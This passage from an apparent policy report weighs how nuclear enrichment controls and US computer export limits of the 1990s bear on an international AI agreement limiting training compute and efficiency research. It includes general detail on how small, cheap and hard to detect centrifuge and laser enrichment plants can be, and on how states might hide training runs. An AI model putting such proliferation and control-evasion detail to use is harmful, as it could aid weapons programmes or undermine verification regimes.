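Five thousand of these machines can produce about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one early implosion bomb. Kemp thinks a whole plant, including the building, piping and control systems, might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. A single diesel generator could power it.

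None of this required rare skills or equipment. The British programme drove its first centrifuges with amplifiers from hi-fi stereos and hired unskilled workers to make parts on an assembly line. Exporters need a licence to sell finished rotor tubes (the part that spins), but most countries could make the tubes from materials that are not under export controls.

The 25-month average somewhat understates the time a state would need, because it covers only the development of a machine ready for mass production. The state would then have to make thousands of the machines and learn to run them together. Union Carbide's estimates included those later stages. In 1960 it expected a country like Germany or Sweden to need about 5 years, one like Israel or Brazil 6.5 and one like Egypt or Cuba 8. In 1964 it raised the first two estimates to 8 and 9 years, but gave 5 and 7 years for countries in those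 groups that knew about American developments. It thought the least industrialized countries could not succeed without foreign advisers and imported equipment.

Kemp's conclusion therefore depends on how much has changed since the 1960s. He correctly points to better machine tools, desktop computers and many more published designs. But the twenty countries in his sample all acquired centrifuges, and many were industrial powers, so they are weaker evidence about a poor country that has never tried to acquire them. Kemp accepts that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq struggled with this.

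A small plant is also easy to hide. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States did not learn of it until Russian officials disclosed it 34 years later. China began work on centrifuges in 1961, and US intelligence remained unsure about this work for almost two decades. Kemp says such plants give off no heat or chemical traces detectable from far away. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery partly disagrees in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, because heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's secret plant at Kangson.

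### Enrichment by laser

A third method, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), is now close to commercial use. *SILEX*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that uranium hexafluoride flows at high speed past an infrared laser, whose light affects the molecules containing uranium-235 slightly more than the others. *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) models a process of this kind. In the model, the gas cools as it expands, and the molecules that have absorbed the light are less likely to condense, so equipment downstream can collect gas slightly richer in uranium-235. SILEX may work the same way, but its owners keep the details secret.

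Global Laser Enrichment completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) licensed the company's planned plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Mercer (2026) reports in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* that the company aims to start commercial production in 2030 but has not yet made a final decision to invest the $1.76 billion. The date could slip, since low uranium prices stalled the company's earlier project, a North Carolina plant licensed in 2012.

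Snyder estimated that a laser plant making about 30 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb, could be smaller than a basketball court. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* uses this estimate to argue that such a plant could fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

The estimate comes from a model, not the actual SILEX design. Science & Global Security's *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016) therefore called for a public assessment by people with access to the real plans. Even if Snyder is right, laser enrichment would make less difference than centrifuges did. A centrifuge plant with the same output is already small enough to hide, and NTI expects powerful lasers to remain difficult for many states to obtain.

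Lasers could do more to weaken the controls themselves. Regulators watch for purchases of the special steel and carbon fibre that advanced centrifuges need, but lasers and precision optics have many civilian buyers. Inspectors also know what a centrifuge hall looks like, but a laser plant might resemble any other industrial building.

### How governments responded

The United States at first refused to share the technology. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015).

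The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, binds only the states that join it. Five members that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined. Four countries have built their first bomb since 1970. India, South Africa and Pakistan had not joined when they built theirs, and North Korea first tested one after announcing its withdrawal.

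After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and to whom. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official at the time, told Kemp that Brazil's programme had been the main reason for the group, and that the Indian test only settled a discussion already under way.

Controls meant to keep states away from plutonium had meanwhile made uranium enrichment more attractive. Officials promoted reactors that produce little plutonium in a form suited to weapons, but those reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries could then supply. When the United States briefly stopped taking orders in 1973, countries that depended on it had another reason to want their own centrifuges.

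In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He used them to help build Pakistan's bomb and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Western intelligence agencies infiltrated his network, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The next year the UN Security Council required every member state to adopt export controls on technologies for making weapons of mass destruction.

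The IAEA had a different weakness, which was that its inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared. Iraq's secret centrifuge programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places. The political scientist Patrick Roberts, in another chapter of Sokolski's book, was still unimpressed in 2014, noting that the agency had detected only one of the four best-known recent cases of illicit nuclear work, North Korea's.

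Some governments also used force and diplomatic pressure. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria had depended on North Korea to build its reactor and did not try again, while Iraq began developing centrifuges in secret. The United States persuaded Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes, but both depended on it for their security. Similar pressure did not stop Pakistan.

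### Why so few states built weapons

Ten of the twenty countries on Kemp's list have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Of those ten, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make the uranium for its first bomb. The other ten countries on the list, including Australia, Italy, Japan and Sweden, had centrifuges but had not built a bomb when Kemp wrote. So the spread of centrifuges led to far fewer new nuclear states than it could have.

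Kemp attributes this mainly to motives. Most capable states seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they needed one. They value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, few face a threat to their existence, and most regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country. He therefore wants governments to do more to reduce demand for weapons. They could offer security guarantees to states that feel threatened, cut existing arsenals so that the bomb loses some of its prestige, and ostracize leaders who seek it, as has happened with chemical weapons.

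He does not want to abolish supply controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks they still hinder more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. But they cannot stop a country from making a simple centrifuge itself. Exporters can also refuse to sell ordinary goods to a suspected weapons programme, but only after somebody has discovered it.

Others give the controls more credit. According to the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit purchases abroad. If so, the controls at least forced them to search for sellers, which left a trail. But Kemp argues that Pakistan and Iran started their own programmes before receiving any help, and might have done better without it. The designs that Khan stole were incomplete and for an unusually difficult machine. Pakistan took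 six years to develop its centrifuge, about three times the average for countries that developed a simple one alone.

Montgomery accepts those facts but judges the nonproliferation regime more favourably, arguing that the spread of centrifuges through Khan's network slowed the spread of weapons. Khan's customers bought from him because they doubted their own abilities and wanted a shortcut. They got bad designs and second-hand parts, without the practical knowledge to make them work. Because they all had the same parts, investigators who found one customer learned what to look for in the others. The United States and Britain could then sabotage or shut down the trade.

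This argument is persuasive about Khan's customers but doesn't refute Kemp, whose main worry is a state that never seeks foreign suppliers. Montgomery's evidence can't show how often that would happen, because it would not include a successful secret programme. Kemp admits that early discovery delayed Pakistan and Iran, though it did not make either give up.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked in 2006 why so few states have nuclear weapons when the number able to build them keeps growing. Montgomery, who cites him, writes that even after a technology becomes available, a state may lack engineers or suitable factories, run its programme badly, or have too little reason to finish. Lack of sufficient motive seems to have kept Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond early exploration. Montgomery and Kemp therefore agree that motives matter, although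 they disagree about how easy the engineering is.

Motives and controls also affect each other. As in Sytsma's model of AI controls, a higher cost mainly deters those who were only just willing to pay. If most states only weakly want the bomb, even leaky controls may deter them, and the treaty weakens that desire further by making a secret programme politically damaging. The historical record can't separate the effects of the treaty from those of the controls, since nearly all of these states faced both.

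### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both uranium enrichment and AI training, better methods reduced the resources required and made the work harder to detect. A centrifuge plant can be hidden, unlike the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge. Barnett fears the same change in AI, with training moving from giant data centres to small clusters. Nuclear supply controls became much less effective, but many states that could have built weapons did not. This history is relevant to whether an AI coalition should put more effort into controls or into gaining members.

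However, uranium enrichment became easier much more slowly than AI training is becoming cheaper. Union Carbide's figures imply that, about fifteen years after Oak Ridge opened, centrifuges had cut the power needed for a small plant around a hundredfold. That reduction averages less than 1.4-fold a year, and most of it came from a single change of method. At this report's central rates, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls a hundredfold in two to four years, and there is no sign that the decline stops there.

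Enrichment also has a physical floor. The 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium in Kemp's example contain 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Since that isotope makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, the minimum amount of natural uranium is

22.5 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,200 kilograms.

Even a perfect enrichment plant would need about three tonnes of uranium to make that bomb material, so inspectors will always have something to track. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute that a dangerous model needs. Toner's imaginary world, in which a bomb takes less uranium every year, is therefore closer to AI than to real nuclear history.

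For the same reason, a nuclear threshold can stay where it is. Inspectors treat uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as usable in weapons. According to Science & Global Security, researchers traced this threshold to a 1954 US government memorandum. Although the United States soon exported research reactors that ran on far more highly enriched fuel, the threshold has lasted because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. By contrast, an absolute threshold for training compute would need lowering every year, and no measurement separates a civilian model from a dangerous one the way enrichment separates 4 percent uranium from 90 percent uranium.

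Theft also gives a state more in AI than it did in uranium enrichment. Khan's stolen designs left Pakistan with years of engineering still to do, and every further bomb needed its own supply of fissile material. A stolen AI model is already finished, and the thief can copy it freely. A lack of skills may delay a state that has to train its own model, much as it delayed Khan's customers, but it offers little protection once a model's parameters have leaked. Montgomery considers AI only as a tool that might help or hinder nuclear programmes, but notes that digital technologies spread more easily than physical ones.

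Commercial demand may be the most important difference between enrichment and AI training. Enrichment has a legitimate civilian market, which is one reason states find it hard to give up, but that market is small. The planned $1.76 billion plant at Paducah could supply almost half of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 will cost up to $15 billion a year, more than eight times the price of the plant.

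A country can also have nuclear electricity without building a bomb, and it can buy the fuel from someone else. With AI, the same model may be both profitable and dangerous. Few states would pay for a model just to help people make pathogens, but that ability may come with the general skill in biology that drug companies want. Automated AI research would be valuable by itself. States are therefore less likely to hold back from developing advanced AI for lack of motive, as Sweden and Japan did with nuclear weapons, unless members of the agreement can buy access to AI's benefits without training the models themselves.

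Governments also had time to learn from the nuclear regime's failures. They tightened export controls after India's test, inspections after the discovery in Iraq and export laws after Khan's exposure. They could respond late because each new bomb programme took years and usually added at most one nuclear state. If governments waited for an AI agreement to fail before strengthening it, a dangerous model might already have spread to several countries.

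## A historical case: the US limits on computer exports in the 1990s

The US limits on computer exports are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than controls on uranium enrichment, because they targeted computing power itself. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China. Officials raised that limit nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

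### A limit that kept rising

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of almost every computer to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through countless dealers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines. The controls then focused on supercomputers, which at the time came almost entirely from the United States and Japan. The two governments at first kept a list of about ten models, and in 1991 they replaced it with a speed threshold.

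The US limit on computer exports was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated each computer's rating from its hardware, ignoring its software and the problem it was solving. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS to 1,500 in 1994.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, and Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy practically none. The third tier had 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how its limits rose. The main steps were:

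| Date | Limit for military users (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines were faster than any computer a Russian civilian could have bought without a licence in 1996. One H100 is thousands of times faster than the 2002 limit.

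### The window between two bounds

Goodman's team wanted to find out whether any speed limit still made sense. They reasoned that a limit is useful only between two bounds.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a rival can get regardless of the controls, either by building it or by buying a model too common to track. Rivals' own machines mattered less. In a companion to its main study of the controls, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) put China's at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and both countries relied on American microprocessors. (GAO was the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.)

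The common models were mostly powerful workstations. They were small, dealers sold thousands of them, and owners could upgrade them without help. One Silicon Graphics machine sold for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could legally import the two-processor version and add processors later. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had formed.

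The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for any important military use that uncontrolled machines cannot already handle. To find it, the team asked engineers what was the least powerful computer they could have used. The answers were often surprisingly low. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Physicists had designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and codebreakers could divide their work among many small computers. Nuclear weapons and codebreaking had been the main reasons for the controls, but the study concluded that the basic work in both fields no longer justified them.

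It did find a group of research uses that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, such as developing acoustic sensors, and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000, such as forecasting the weather over a battlefield. The lower bound was rising towards both:

| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next group of important uses (MTOPS) | Width of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 1.7-fold |
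| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 1997 (projected) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Before 2000 (projected) | over 16,000 | scattered, more demanding uses | unclear |

A limit of 7,000 was therefore reasonable in 1996 but out of date by 1997, when the government would have to give up controlling the first group of uses. It would have to give up controlling the second group before the end of the decade.

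The window never closed completely, because a few uses needed far more speed. The Air Force, for example, wanted 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS aboard its radar aircraft. But the team suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrolled machines, or soon would be. In 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer published a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They still considered controls viable, though much weaker than before. They found it hard to name a use that was extremely important, that a rival would really pursue, and that a limit on computers would seriously delay.

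The 1995 study recommended that the government recalculate both bounds at least once a year, but the government took three and a half years to change the limits for the third tier.

### The dispute over the government's reasons

*Export Controls* (1998), GAO's main study of the 1996 decision, found that Goodman's team had offered no empirical evidence for the lower bound. The team had not estimated the cost of tracking computers, and had said only that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines. GAO asked government agencies for cases of rivals illegally upgrading American computers, and they had none. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on described everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

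The government knew even less about the upper bound. Before the limits went up, nobody had assessed what Russia or China would do with faster computers. The Commerce Department defended the decision by calling the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and denying that computers were a "choke point" for military production, according to *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' record of a 1998 hearing. GAO answered that this position seemed inconsistent with the Defense Department's duty to identify technologies critical to the military.

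After the change, the number of export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. China bought 77 fast computers without individual licences in less than two years. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine for illegally exporting 17 others to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress then required the President to justify each further increase in the limit in a report on foreign supply, every military use of computers up to the new limit, and the effect on national security.

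GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) found that the President's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. The Defense Department replied that examples were enough, because almost all military work benefits from computers. The administration had chosen the 28,000 MTOPS limit because it expected a machine with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001.

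GAO also found a more basic problem with applying the limit to one machine at a time. People had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters with a combined speed of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. India already had a cluster built from ordinary parts. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, and the Commerce and Defense Departments generally agreed with its findings about clusters. The departments rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence of such a study when it asked.

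The 70,000 figure probably overstates what the clusters could do. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, and that without a manufacturer's software its users had to schedule their work by hand. Goodman's team had left clusters out of the lower bound in 1995 because slow connections made them poor at tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as weather forecasting. Clusters were much better at work that splits into independent pieces, such as codebreaking. GAO's finding is therefore strong evidence that the controls had failed for codebreaking, but weaker evidence about the uses that still set the upper bound.

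GAO listed twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system, none of which the government had fully evaluated. One was a relative threshold, which would have required licences only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. The existing limit was already following the market. In January 2001 President Clinton raised it to 85,000 and said he favoured ending the controls, which he kept only because the law required them. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the speed of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted by 217 to 207 to keep the legal requirements.

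At each step, officials had a fair idea of what computers manufacturers were about to sell, which let them measure the lower bound for the export limit. They mostly guessed at the upper bound because they knew very little about what a rival could do with those computers.

### The same window in AI

Goodman's team did not write about AI, but we can infer equivalent bounds for an AI agreement from their framework. The lower bound would be the training compute a non-participant can assemble from chips the coalition can't control, and the upper bound would be the training compute a dangerous model needs.

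In the 1990s the window closed mainly because the lower bound rose by about a third each year. Goodman and colleagues recognised that better algorithms reduce the computing power a task needs. They also mentioned a common claim that scientists with poor hardware invent better methods to compensate, much as DeepSeek later trained a leading model on restricted chips. But they expected military requirements to change slowly enough that officials could review them less often than the machines.

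In AI, the window narrows from both sides, and at this report's central rates the upper bound usually falls faster than the lower bound rises. The compute needed for a capability that no model has reached falls threefold a year because of better methods, while better chips give a non-participant with a steady budget about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for four fifths of the narrowing. They would account for nearly half even if the non-participant's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total.

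A wide window therefore gives less protection than its width suggests. The 1995 window was only 1.7-fold wide and lasted less than two years. In the earlier example of a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s, the dangerous model needs about 40 times the compute the cluster can provide, yet that window lasts only 2.7 years, compared with about twelve years at the pace of the 1990s.

Military users also often needed answers quickly. A computer that takes an hour to identify an incoming missile is useless, so a limit on speed could prevent some uses. Training has no such deadline, so a developer with half as many chips can run them for twice as long, although beyond some length of run it would do better to wait for improved methods.

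The upper bound is also harder to measure in AI. Goodman's team could interview engineers who had already designed the aircraft, but nobody yet knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. When the limit could no longer prevent a group of military uses, the United States could raise it and keep restricting the computers needed for more demanding uses. A coalition could do the same for AI only if it was willing to let the first dangerous capability spread.

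Some differences favour the coalition. AI chips come from fewer makers than the computers of the 1990s did, though the difference is one of degree, because American companies already designed nearly all microprocessors in 1995. Dozens of independent manufacturers put those microprocessors into millions of consumer products. Today TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and a few large companies own most of them.

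Training a leading model also takes far more chips than exceeding the old speed limits did. Eight processors were enough for the 26,000 MTOPS machine of 2001, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. A single H100 would be uncontrollable by the standards of Goodman's team. It is small, millions of comparable chips are in use, and it costs about $25,000, much less than the $500,000 below which the team thought many universities and company departments could afford a machine. Gathering thousands of H100s unnoticed is much harder, but it becomes easier as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

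In January 2003 the United States lifted most of its controls on general-purpose microprocessors, so civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could import them for a cluster without a licence, though military buyers there still needed one. The rules it introduced in October 2022 cover advanced chips as well as supercomputers, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision of those rules by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. A buyer can no longer get around the limit on supercomputers simply by ordering the same chips separately.

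A treaty that exempts small clusters, as MIRI's proposal does, could reopen that gap, because developers could spread a training run across several of them. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many small clusters each owner has and whether they are connected.

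## Restricting research that makes training cheaper

If training efficiency triples each year, better training methods do far more than better chips to shorten the time before a non-participant can build a dangerous model. A coalition could therefore try to slow research into those methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out the MIRI treaty whose compute limits were discussed earlier. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think compute limits would fail without it.

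One of their reasons is the steady fall in compute requirements, which would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. Another is that progress sometimes jumps. By the estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate, and Gundlach's experiments suggest that it reduces compute by far more in large runs. Inspectors can plan for a steady decline but might get no warning of a jump. Researchers might also find an approach other than deep learning that needs very little compute, which a compute limit wouldn't cover.

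### What the draft agreement would ban

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

1. training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable, or that sharply reduce the compute they need
2. methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored data centres, or for getting around the compute limits
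3. better ways of manufacturing AI chips
4. faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

The list doesn't include better training data, which may account for much of the past savings. Regulators could treat a new way of filtering text as a training method, but a developer that paid experts to write better material would probably not break the rule. The compute needed for a given capability could therefore keep falling even if everyone complied.

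The members would set up an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to decide what counts as restricted research. Its research division, with a representative from each member state, would class this research as controlled or banned. Members would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach, publish or host it. Without such broad wording, a company in one country could hire someone in a second to run experiments on chips in a third, and no government would clearly be responsible. The division could redraw the categories as the field changed, but an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could veto its changes.

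The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret until the government releases it, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have in 1979, when the government sued to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb but later dropped the case.

### How inspectors would look for banned research

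Article IX would require each member to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. Anyone who accidentally made a restricted discovery could securely report it to the agency.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were now working on related ones, and each interviewee's own government could supervise the interview. The officials could also track where these people worked, and place auditors in organisations, such as former AI companies, whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could claim asylum in other member states.

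Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors would have to follow. Scher and colleagues collected rough numbers in 2025:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of one Amazon AI laboratory would trust to build a leading model with a huge budget | under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
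| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a guess. The contributors named for six leading models total 2,708, and Scher and colleagues roughly doubled that number to allow for companies that don't name theirs.

The first two rows count people who can build a leading model, but more people than that can find a cheaper way to train one. Muon, for example, came from entrants in a public contest who used only eight chips. Officials could plausibly interview 5,000 people, but the number worth watching is probably closer to the tens of thousands who attend conferences.

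Inspectors would also look for new methods in the training runs that the treaty allows. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over all its code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. If members drew up the list when the agreement began and never added to it, these runs could use only methods that existed before the agreement. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be a sign that someone had done banned research.

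The list has drawbacks. The Coalition Technical Body could add to it, so the freeze would last only as long as the United States and China wanted it to. Companies would have to reveal their secret methods to both governments or stop using them. If the list became public, non-participants could use it as a guide.

Nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP, or clusters of up to 16 H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* compares in size to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. That leaves plenty of room for experiments. The first record in the GPT-2 speed contest took 45 minutes on eight H100s, and at 40 percent utilization this comes to

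8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,700 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the level at which monitoring starts. A researcher could therefore discover a method like Muon without ever starting a run that inspectors would see. The approved list would stop developers from openly using the method in a larger run, and it would make methods that only pay off at scale much harder to develop.

### Stopping the research

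The coalition could ban research that makes training cheaper, keep the results secret, or refuse to share them with certain countries. Only a ban slows the efficiency gains themselves, and in the earlier calculation, slowing those gains would give the coalition the most time.

A ban on research that makes training cheaper would require most of the world's capable developers to be in member states. Within those states, it might deter most people without much inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Far fewer people would work on a method they couldn't publish or get paid for, even if inspectors never caught those who did.

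Determined groups could still evade restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues concede that a project to develop an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Barnett expects that governments unwilling to open their military data centres to inspectors may also refuse access to classified research, and a government with no secret programme would struggle to prove that it had none. Because there are few leading researchers, rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into government work.

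AI systems that do research could make the head counts irrelevant. Scher and colleagues thought the models available when they wrote weren't obviously capable of substantially advancing AI. They also thought verifying that nobody is training a new model would be much easier than verifying that nobody is using an old one for forbidden research. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. If an agreement signed now let companies keep running such models, it would have to require monitoring of what the models were used for, which the draft mostly avoids.

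### Keeping results secret

If members keep their methods secret, their researchers can continue working, but outsiders learn the methods later or not at all. This delays outsiders without changing the rate of progress.

AI companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but they still publish others. DeepSeek, for example, described V3 in a paper. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing efficient methods for distributed training in 2026, research that Article VIII would restrict. Restricting these papers looks like the best place for governments to begin, because each new one makes small, unmonitored clusters more useful to someone hiding a training run, and asking a few companies to withhold them would have very little effect on ordinary users of AI.

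Governments have legal tools for keeping research secret. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But the orders apply to patent applications, and a company can keep a training method secret without applying for a patent.

Secret research also produces methods that others could steal. If members reduced the compute needed for training threefold each year and kept the improvements secret for three years, one successful theft would cut the thief's compute requirement 27-fold. A three-year ban on research would leave much less to steal.

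### Denying knowledge to states outside

Members could also share methods freely among themselves while keeping them from everyone else. US export law already has a similar rule, known as "deemed exports", which treats telling a foreign national about a controlled technology as exporting it. An American company needs a licence to do this even if the conversation takes place in the United States.

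Restrictions on research don't affect knowledge that is already public, and they are hard to enforce once a researcher has left the country. None of the inspection methods listed in Article IX would stop a researcher from moving to a state outside the agreement. Barnett warns that researchers might move to states that refuse to cooperate with tracking, where officials couldn't interview them.

Paying researchers to stay may work better than trying to stop them from leaving. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons. A 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists and other technical experts. A coalition could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs under the agreement, and try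 to attract the best researchers from states outside it. Only a few thousand people work at the top companies, so this would be cheap compared with what those companies spend on chips.

Controls on knowledge would not prevent distillation, because a follower can train on a model's answers without knowing how that model was made. To stop distillation, companies would have to restrict who can use their models and watch for customers collecting answers in bulk.

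Western governments agreed on secrecy for the centrifuge only after its basic design was public, which is a discouraging precedent for restricting AI research. The Transformer and many later methods are also already public. Restrictions could keep future methods from non-participants, but they could still start with the published ones.

### Withholding cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

A dispute over cryptography shows how withholding research works in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better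 time for AI to gain the ability to find such attacks, because the internet is moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers and researchers can still test these before everyone depends on them.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for quantum-resistant codes, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

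VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, became alarmed when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described their progress in AI code-breaking. Officials asked the companies to pause the work rather than only keep it secret, partly because they feared China might steal it. All three paused, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November.

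The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and first access to significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that codes become trustworthy by surviving open attack. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The joint statement cites her argument approvingly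 and mentions no pause, although Reuters' sources say both companies had already paused.

Her point about containment also applies to training methods. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so secrecy at one would not have stopped the other. This is a strong objection to secrecy by a single country, but a weaker one to an agreement that also stopped the research in China, or to controls aimed at states whose developers have no comparable models to search with.

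Her point about open attack is harder to apply to training research. Finding a weak code early gives its users time to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to quantum-resistant codes by mid-2027, and once others have done the same, the secret will be much less valuable. A cheaper training method has no similar fix. It would stay useful to a state outside the agreement until someone found a better one, so the coalition might have to keep it secret for as long as the agreement lasted.

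VandeHei writes that the talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. A few companies in one country, working closely with their government, can evidently keep a secret that long. Keeping training methods secret for years, across many companies and at least two rival governments, would be far harder.

### Would the delay be worth the cost?

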